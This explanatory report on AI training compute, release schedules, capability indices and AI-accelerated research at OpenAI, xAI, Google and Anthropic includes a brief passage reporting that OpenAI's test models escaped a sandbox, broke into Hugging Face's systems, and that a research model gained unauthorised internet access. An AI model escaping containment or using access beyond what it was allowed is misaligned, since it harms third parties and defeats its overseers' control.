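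The team started the run with many known problems unsolved, because fixing them all first would have meant a longer delay. New hardware also fails most often early in its life. One team member recalled that the expected finishing date was at one point two years away. The date moved closer as engineers fixed faults and improved the software during training, and some of their changes helped more than expected. What looked like several separate bugs was a single error in a simple summation in PyTorch, the programming library they were using. That explanation had received the fewest votes when the team voted on the likely cause, but correcting the error removed all the symptoms.

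The length of this run therefore depended partly on how quickly engineers found faults. The work took hundreds of people, one of whom called it "almost all of OpenAI's effort". A second large run at the same time would have needed more staff as well as more chips.

By the time of the podcast, the team thought data had become the limit. "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce," one speaker said. Another explained that the network design behind GPT models learns a great deal from text but can understand it only to a certain depth. The team expected to raise that limit through many small improvements in how much a model learns from the same text, "10% here, 20% there". If training compute grows fivefold a year, an efficient run needs about 2.2 times as much text each year. If the supply of text stayed fixed, OpenAI would need four or five improvements of 20 percent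 every year, or eight or nine of 10 percent, to compensate.

Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* interpreted a similar statement by the company's chief executive too broadly, as the end of OpenAI's struggle for computing power. A year later, in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked why the company had shut down its video generator. Brockman answered that OpenAI wouldn't have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that the "pain" of dividing up compute was increasing. Both statements can be true, because in 2025 the team was describing what would make a pretrained model better, while in 2026 Brockman was describing how many things the company could do at once.

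### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5, according to Epoch AI. The model that OpenAI released as GPT-5 in August 2025 probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did.

According to Epoch AI, the reasoning methods that developers discovered around September 2024 could let them match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer gets an equally good result from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, which reduces the total from $202 million to $22 million.

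Developers could scale up post-training with little effect on total compute only while it was a small share of the total. When pretraining takes 100 times as much compute as post-training, tripling post-training raises the total by only 2 percent. Once the two are equal, tripling post-training doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from using a hundredth of pretraining's compute to matching it in eight months.

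OpenAI put its effort into post-training because this improved models with relatively little compute. The company could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, chips and data to do so. Time was especially short because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

Nobody at OpenAI has confirmed this account, but the timing of other companies' models supports part of it. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and wasn't clearly better than its rivals. A cause that affected several companies, such as better returns from post-training, fits this pattern better than a problem specific to OpenAI.

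When GPT-4.5 came out, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, similarly concluded that pretraining wasn't the best use of compute that year. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), he points out that o1, an earlier and smaller reasoning model, beat GPT-4.5 on most problems. He expected pretraining to become the best use of compute again once the easy gains from reasoning had run out.

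The cost of serving a large model is a rival explanation for the size of GPT-5's final training run. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 to 30 times the price of its GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) reported that the company hadn't decided whether to keep offering the model to developers because it was so expensive to run. A smaller GPT-5 avoided that problem. But as Epoch AI notes, OpenAI could have trained a large model and then taught a small one to imitate it, and the small one would have been cheap to serve. So serving cost explains OpenAI's doubts about keeping GPT-4.5 better than it explains the size of GPT-5's final run.

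GPT-4.5's quality may also have discouraged OpenAI. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company probably thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster". This is an outsider's guess, but if it is right, OpenAI's disappointment would have strengthened the case for post-training, since coding is one of the skills that reasoning methods improved with the least compute.

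### From Abilene to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected that post-training could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year before becoming too expensive, and that large new clusters would come into use over the same period. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eleven months after the forecast.

The model that OpenAI was training in March 2026 at Abilene, the Stargate site in Texas, was more likely GPT-5.5 than GPT-6. On 12 March, Sam Altman told an infrastructure conference that the company was training "what I think will be the best model in the world" there. *GPT 6*, a reference page from LifeArchitect, takes this to be GPT-6. But press reports later that month said that a base model code-named Spud had recently finished pretraining. Brockman described Spud to Kantrowitz as "a new pretrain"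 that contained about two years of research, and later confirmed that it was GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April. GPT-5.5 was also trained at Abilene, on Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to an OpenAI statement relayed in CalcSnippets' *OpenAI’s 10GW Compute Push Is the Kind of Infrastructure Story*.

*Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives Astra's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, seven weeks after Altman's remark. If the March run was Astra, OpenAI must have added newer text after the run began. The site's computing capacity also suggests a later start. Until at least late March, Abilene had the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, roughly what Astra alone needed, and by May it had twice that. The simplest sequence is that Spud used the site first and Astra followed as new buildings opened.

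The number of chips is better documented. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) repeats OpenAI's figure of more than 100,000 chips. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, Nvidia's chief executive identifies them as Grace Blackwells. PC Gamer describes them as 100,000 server racks, but OpenAI's figure is the right one, because 100,000 racks of 72 chips each would hold 7.2 million chips, far more than OpenAI has.

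At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. Only the length of pretraining is unknown, so the table compares the total compute for several possible lengths with the range that Epoch AI derived from GPT-4.5's cluster, 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Length of Astra's pretraining | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.5–2.2× |
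| 65 days | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.0–4.7× |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.4–6.5× |
| 120 days | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.9–8.6× |

Epoch AI's forecast was almost certainly correct. Astra's training compute exceeded even the highest estimate for GPT-4.5 if its pretraining lasted more than 65 days, and OpenAI probably had time for that. If pretraining began when Spud's ended, around 24 March, OpenAI had about 138 days before 9 August, when it reportedly postponed a release that was almost ready. A 65-day run would have left about ten weeks for post-training and tests. Post-training adds to Astra's total too, and OpenAI's description of the run as its largest also supports the forecast.

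The reason behind the forecast is harder to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model do what people intend) without saying how they compared. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives a different account. Relying on leaks, it says that OpenAI moved compute to pretraining about nine months earlier because it had realised that Anthropic was ahead there, and that Google's Gemini 3 convinced Altman to replace OpenAI's ageing base model. If so, competition caused the return to larger runs, and Epoch AI was right partly for reasons other than the one it gave.

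凤凰网 also repeats a popular claim that every OpenAI model through GPT-5.5 was built on a base from May 2024, when GPT-4o was released. Brockman contradicts this for GPT-5.5, since he described Spud, the base of that model, as new. OpenAI had also pretrained the much larger GPT-4.5 in the meantime. The company kept pretraining throughout, but for more than a year it didn't build its main products on its largest model.

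Astra is smaller than its name suggests. Each whole number in the GPT series used to mean about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Astra's name puts it two steps above GPT-4, but a 90-day pretraining run would put it at about 37 times GPT-4's training compute, which is less than one step. Its price of $10 and $50 per million tokens is also far below GPT-4.5's. The price may not reflect the cost of serving the model, and Astra's size is secret, but newer chips seem to have weakened the objection that large models cost too much to serve.

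OpenAI is already planning a larger run. Huang mentioned plans to bring 400,000 chips online for the next one. If they were the same kind as Astra's, they would perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Leaks described a model code-named Doug, whose pretraining run would be OpenAI's largest so far and might use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips.

### Pauses for safety in 2026

OpenAI also stopped work for reasons unrelated to chips or data. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Shortly before Astra's planned release, OpenAI decided that the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Axios reports that the company delayed the release for more tests. 凤凰网 dates the decision to about 9 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so the delay lasted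 at most about 25 days.

OpenAI also paused training twice. On 18 August, it announced that it would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, an August Axios report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

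If the second pause left all of Astra's 100,000 chips idle, OpenAI lost about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or four and a half times GPT-4's training compute. The real loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI could use the chips to serve users or train weaker models. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, so a developer that did no training during them would lose about 7 percent of a year's training time.

These delays were short by OpenAI's standards. The company released GPT-4 seven months after its training ended, and GPT-4.5 probably five months after. Astra came out 126 days after the date of its newest training text, a period that included later training, tests and the postponement. OpenAI had apparently shortened its schedule enough to add a pause and still finish sooner than before.

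Permanent changes may delay training more than the pauses did. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and every new model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by the company's own staff and another before release. Safety also affects choices made before training begins. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI says that its alignment work extended to the composition of the pretraining data. If a later test shows that such a choice was wrong, the company may have to repeat months of pretraining.

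### The largest data centre and a late Grok 5

xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, had the largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2, yet the company's next big model was overdue. Nearly all that outsiders know about the model comes from Musk, mostly through posts on X and remarks to investors. An Indian newspaper carried one set of these statements in Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, a report from the news agency IANS, and 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) collects most of the others.

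| Date | What Musk said | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 5 will have 6 trillion parameters | 凤凰网 |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 is training seven models, including one of 6 trillion parameters and one of 10 trillion | 凤凰网 |
| Late May 2026 | A base model of 1.5 trillion parameters, called V9, has finished training | Free Press Journal |
| June 2026 | A new model, trained from scratch, will come out every month for the rest of the year | Free Press Journal |
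| August 2026 | Grok 5 will learn from all the data SpaceX has produced in 25 years | 凤凰网 |
| November 2026 | Grok 5 may need another two or three months | 凤凰网 |
| December 2026 | The team has spent six to eight months rewriting its software | 凤凰网 |

At the end of 2025, Grok 5 was due for release in the first quarter of 2026. It still hadn't appeared in early December, eight months after that quarter ended, and Musk's latest estimate is January or February 2027. Musk is unreliable on release dates but more credible when he reports bad news. In November, he admitted that Grok 4.8, then in testing, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as International Business Times UK also reported.

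A chip shortage probably did not cause the delay. If SpaceX needed more chips for its most important model, it would have good reason to keep the ones it rents to Anthropic, its direct competitor. That agreement covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips, roughly three times as many as OpenAI used to pretrain Astra, though many of the rented chips are older and slower.

Bloomberg found that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1, the older site in Memphis, after having trouble training Grok there (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Engineers tried to link the site to two others more than ten miles away, but the connection was too slow. The network inside Colossus 1 was ageing, and the site contained several generations of Nvidia chips. Mixed chips slow pretraining because the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones at each step. A customer that runs many separate jobs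 can avoid this more easily. The newer sites contain only Blackwell chips.

Estimates of xAI's hardware therefore count Colossus 1 in full, although it was much less useful to the company for a single large run. Anthropic's rent also gave SpaceX a financial reason for the deal. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2, where xAI trains Grok 5, so the deal may take some useful chips away from Grok.

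Dividing the newer site among seven models would also slow each of them. In November, all of Colossus 2 could have finished a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 19 days. If seven models shared it equally, each would take about 133 days to finish a run of that size. The run would have taken longer in April, when the site was smaller. Musk didn't say how the company divided the chips or how much compute each model needed.

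Parameter counts alone don't show how much compute Grok 5 needs. Suppose it has 6 trillion parameters and uses about a sixteenth of them on each token. At 20 tokens per active parameter, pretraining would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than GPT-4's estimated total. At the ratio of tokens to active parameters DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, it would take 5.7 × 10²⁶. Colossus 2 could do the first run in hours and the second in about 11 days. If xAI has been training a model of this kind since April, either it plans to use far more text, or something other than the main run is taking up the time.

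The software rewrite could plausibly explain part of the later delay. According to Musk, engineers replaced the programs for training, reinforcement learning and serving users with new ones in C and C++, with help from people who had worked on SpaceX's rockets and satellites. If they finished around December, they started between April and June. In that case, the rewrite began after the first quarter had ended, so it would not explain the original missed deadline and may have been a response to it.

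New data may also have changed the plan. In August, Musk announced that xAI would train Grok 5 on SpaceX's engineering records, four months after he said a model of the planned size was already in training. To use the new data, xAI had to add it to a run already under way, train the finished base model further, or restart training.

The company chose to add records from the coding tool Cursor to Grok 4.5 through further training. In May, Musk said that training for the V9 base had included a large amount of Cursor data. In June, he gave a slightly different account, saying that the company had added the data in "supplemental training". Small experiments suggest that adding good data late reduces performance only slightly, provided that the model sees some of it early. Musk reported that Grok 4.5 came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus in early tests, but measuring how much the late addition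 reduced performance would require a comparison with a version trained on the Cursor data from the start.

### Google's lab and Google's cloud business

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, competes for them with Google Cloud, which rents and sells computing power to other companies. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, an article for SemiAnalysis, that the cloud business had won. They estimate that Google was selling Anthropic directly more than 20 percent of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. That doesn't include the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rented.

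Google made the decision for financial reasons. Kan and colleagues put the yearly revenue of its Gemini models at about $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. They expected its cloud business to be making more than $73 billion a year by the end of 2027 from renting AI capacity to others, plus another $120 billion from chip sales. They add that Meta and SpaceX also sell spare capacity but can take it back for their own research, whereas Google signed long contracts. On this view, Google gave up chips that its lab might need for a later run and could not get back.

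Kan and colleagues published the article on 7 August, two days after Koray Kavukcuoglu took over day-to-day management of Google's lab from its co-founder, Demis Hassabis. Several of the lab's best-known researchers left to start a new company, after others had left its reinforcement learning team. Google had cancelled a model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, without announcing it. Kan and colleagues had heard that it was only about as good as a much older Anthropic model. They concluded that the lab's odds of producing the best model again had "dropped to zero".

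Google released Gemini 4 within three months. In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published its results under the headline *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Another version, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend on Google's own index of capability. An October article in Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reports that Google credited this to more compute and organizational investment. The company said its progress hadn't otherwise sped up, although AI now wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

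Kan and colleagues' prediction was wrong, but they may have been right in their main premise that a shortage of compute and poor organisation were holding the lab back. Google says that more compute and better organisation helped. The timing complicates this explanation, though, because Google had probably committed most of the chips for Gemini 4 before it changed the lab's leaders in August. Frontier pretraining has usually taken about three months, with post-training and tests still to follow. The cancelled model and the resignations that Kan and colleagues saw that month resulted from earlier decisions, and the next model was already in development.

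Even Google's explanation changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the effect grew quickly or the two statements were about different periods. A developer knows the most about its own models, but it also has reasons to stress one cause to regulators and another to investors or staff.

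### What a single history can establish

Companies choose which facts to publish. OpenAI disclosed how many chips it used to train Astra, which advertises its size, but not how long the run lasted, which outsiders would need to estimate compute properly. The GPT-4.5 team discussed its difficulties after overcoming them. A cancelled model such as Gemini 3.5 Pro leaves almost no public record, even though cancelled models might be the best evidence of what holds developers back.

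Each history also lacks a comparison case. No one can observe how GPT-5 would have turned out if OpenAI had had twice the chips, or another six months without competitors. Comparing companies helps only a little, because xAI and OpenAI differ in staff, software and customers as well as in hardware. A single case can't separate explanations that predict the same outcome. For example, more expensive post-training, new clusters and fear of Anthropic would each have led OpenAI to make GPT-6 larger.

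Forecasts are a fairer test of a theory than explanations written afterward, because nobody can adjust them to fit the result. Epoch AI was right about GPT-6, Kan and colleagues were proved wrong about Google within three months, and Musk was wrong about Grok 5 by most of a year. But three forecasts are too few to judge a theory, and anyone extending the long-run growth in compute would have made the same prediction as Epoch AI.

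Individual cases are most useful for disproving claims that allow no exceptions. OpenAI built its best model on the largest run in its history, after many people had concluded from GPT-4.5 that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. xAI's Colossus 2 shows that the company with the largest data centre won't always have the best model. This doesn't mean that chips matter little, since xAI might have been even later with fewer of them.

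## Release dates and capability scores: whether frequent releases mean faster progress

Companies keep most of a model's history secret, but they announce its release. Anyone can count how often new models appear, and benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much better each one is. Together, release dates and scores help test whether developers are progressing faster or only releasing models more often.

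### New releases and new base models

The table lists the main releases since February 2025 and the time since the same company's previous entry. It leaves out smaller and specialised versions and some updates, so the real gaps between releases are often shorter.

| Developer | Model | Announced | Gap in months | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | | New |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 | Not disclosed |
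| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 4 | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 4 | New |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 4 | New |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 2 | Not disclosed, perhaps unchanged |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2 | Not disclosed, perhaps unchanged |
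| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 2 | Probably new and larger |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | By July 2026 | 3 or less | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 2 or more | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1 | Not disclosed |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | | Improved |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 8 | New |
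| Google | Gemini 4 | October 2026 | 11 | Not disclosed |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | | New |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 | Unclear, with ten times Grok 3's reinforcement learning |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 4 | Not disclosed, perhaps unchanged |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | June 2026 (private test) | 7 | New |

"Perhaps unchanged" is a guess based on the version number, and such guesses can be wrong. For example, OpenAI built GPT-5.5 on a new base model, although the name sounds like an update of GPT-5.

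OpenAI's releases came two to five months apart, but its confirmed new base models came out in February 2025, April 2026 and September 2026, with gaps of 14 and 4 months. Much of its release schedule therefore reflects post-training. The last gap is short partly because the development of GPT-5.5 and Astra overlapped. OpenAI was probably still testing one when it began training the other.

Overlapping projects can shorten the gaps between releases without making any single model quicker to build. A developer that needs a year for each model, and always has three under way at different stages, can release one every four months. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, so the two projects must have finished at about the same time.

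Each release can also improve less when releases are more frequent. If models improve by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a developer that releases a model every six months gains 7 points each time, and one that releases a model every two months gains about 2.3.

Companies also choose when to release their models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public, and its staff used the model before and after the announcement. OpenAI delayed Astra by up to 25 days to run more safety tests, and a delay of that length makes a two-month gap between releases about 40 percent longer. Release dates are therefore a poor measure of how fast companies train models, unless they are combined with capability scores.

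### What the capability index measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges dozens of benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI assigns each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, and assigns each model a capability, C. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch AI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all its scores, which lets it compare models that took different tests if enough other models took both. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5.

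The best capability score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year. This suggests that more than half of the recent pace came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning rather than from better pretraining alone. But developers have put little effort into non-reasoning models since then, so 6 points probably understates what pretraining could have achieved.

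In November 2026 the best score moved above this trend. Epoch AI's newsletter, The Epoch Brief, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points more than GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5 would have reached only about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of it. Two companies reached this level within weeks of each other, so a lucky result for one model probably doesn't explain the increase.

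A point on the index has no fixed practical value. Going from 150 to 160 may matter far more to a company's customers than going from 160 to 170, or far less. Most benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks that a program can grade, so the index is weak evidence of whether a model can choose a good research question or manage a project. The index alone is also not enough to identify why a score rose, since more training compute, better data or longer reasoning on each answer can all raise it.

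Benchmarks are becoming less useful for comparing the best models, because those models now get nearly everything right on some of them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described how the skills that matter most to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models get better at them.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, known as AECI, from public and internal benchmarks. On its chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 points and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, scored about 161. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

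Anthropic also fitted two straight lines to its scores, one up to a chosen model and one from that model on. With the break at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.3 times the old rate. With the break one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, it rose from 15.5 to 28.8, only 1.9 times the old rate.

With so few models after the break, the result depends heavily on the announcement date. Eight points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had waited until June to announce the same model, the rate would have been 24.

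Soon after the announcement, Todd considered several explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought the most plausible were a fluke or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested to him that it was about five times larger. Compute estimates also suggest a large run. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2025, and Ryan Greenblatt guessed 10²⁷ for Mythos eleven months later. These figures imply that Anthropic's training compute grew nearly eightfold a year, compared with fivefold for the industry, so Mythos could have been on the industry's trend and still a big step for Anthropic. Neither figure is reliable enough to settle the question.

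Anthropic's choice of benchmarks may also have exaggerated the jump. Todd's best guess was that AECI contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's index among the strongest models. An outside attempt to convert the Mythos score to Epoch AI's scale put the model on the existing trend, but a commenter pointed out that the conversion used Anthropic's own data, so it wasn't an independent check. Todd also noted that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that error raised all the scores equally, so it can't have produced a jump between two models. Such a jump would require Anthropic to have tuned Mythos to the internal tests more than it tuned Opus 4.6.

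Anthropic denied the third possibility, that AI had begun to speed up its research, in the case of Mythos. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, done without much help from the weaker models available at the time. It kept the details of the advance secret.

Staff did think Mythos made them more productive. In an informal poll with 130 responses, the average reported speed-up was about fourfold. Todd distrusted such answers because METR had found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. He preferred Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6-fold, which he thought would speed up overall progress about 1.2-fold. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up at 1.6-fold for engineering and about 1.15-fold for AI progress overall.

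The overall effect is smaller because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Greenblatt's formula for this is

research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute held constant, labour has to become 3.5 times as productive to double research progress. Anthropic thought that doubling its overall progress would take a speed-up of about 40 times, ten times what its staff reported. Part of this gap comes from definitions, because overall progress also depends on the compute used in the training run itself. But the gap is so large that the two sides must also have disagreed about how much research depends on chips.

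Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speedup from code output rather than opinion polls. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, they would be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive under a standard economic model. By Greenblatt's formula, that speeds up research 1.8-fold. Kwa listed reasons why the true number could be lower, chiefly that AI writes longer code for the same purpose and that people now ask for code they would never have bothered to write. His central estimate was that researchers are about 2.5 times as productive, which corresponds to a 1.7-fold speedup in research.

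Later models made a one-off jump look less likely. A single large training run should have raised scores once, after which they would have kept rising at the old rate. Opus 4.7 scored on the old trend, but it came out so soon after Mythos that Anthropic must have developed the two in parallel, so its score is weak evidence of the trend after Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought a one-off jump could explain the public models' scores. He wrote that this explanation no longer worked once Anthropic's unreleased models were included, and that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

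A rough calculation supports him. At its old rate, Anthropic would have gained about 16 points in a year. Mythos gained about five points more than expected from two months at that rate, so a year with one such jump and otherwise normal progress would add 21 points, or 1.3 times the old rate. An acceleration of 1.9 times would mean about 30 points in a year, which would require later models to have beaten the trend too.

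### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The estimate of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes in detail. METR put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees on the project for eleven weeks, from August to October. It interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks (including scores for unreleased models), training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

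METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish was that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Epoch AI's public scores show a similar acceleration to the lower figure. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the best score rose 24 points in 15 months, or 19 a year, about 1.4 times the trend of 14 points a year. The evidence of acceleration therefore doesn't come only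 from Anthropic's own tests, though those tests show a larger one.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The models weren't yet making highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life".

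The assessment changed what METR expected. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample and question framing. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Even so, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. After seeing the internal data, the team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports.

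Outsiders can't examine that conclusion about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR reports that the redactions covered most of the evidence it had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject.

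The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed in emphasis. The public version said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold in July.

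If AI doubled overall progress while training compute kept growing at its old rate, training methods must have improved much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this would mean for researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose methods used to provide a share s of the growth in effective compute. To double the total on their own, they have to improve faster by a factor of

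1 + 1/s

The factor is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. With compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, s is about 0.4 and the factor is 3.5. Cotra used 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much AI contributed to it.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and compute for experiments keeps growing as before, labour has to speed up four- to ninefold to make progress two to three times as fast. Cotra raised the estimate to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported a similar speed-up, twelvefold, but this agreement is weak evidence because METR itself had found such reports unreliable.

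Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling both labour and compute triples research progress, so labour needn't speed up ninefold. Labour then accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Multiplying this by the 80 percent that METR credits to AI gives 44 percent, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

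METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is not the same as compute for experiments. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 was about 4.3 times that of a year earlier, but this includes the cost of serving customers. Nobody outside the company can say how far Tadepalli's argument applies without knowing how much went to experiments and how fast that amount had grown before. The two accounts also overlap. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, both were necessary for the gain.

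### A forecast that ties progress to compute

A year earlier, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), by researchers at MIT and METR, had treated compute as the only limit. It forecast how much a compute slowdown would delay AI agents. Progress was measured by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. The time horizon at 50 percent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

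The model has two parts. The time horizon, Y, depends on effective training compute, which is training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, A. Methods improve through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The term with β allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and λ is the return on extra experiments. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If each tenfold increase in effective compute also multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor, then

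growth of Y = constant × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute. Compute for each then grows at the same rate as the total, and halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

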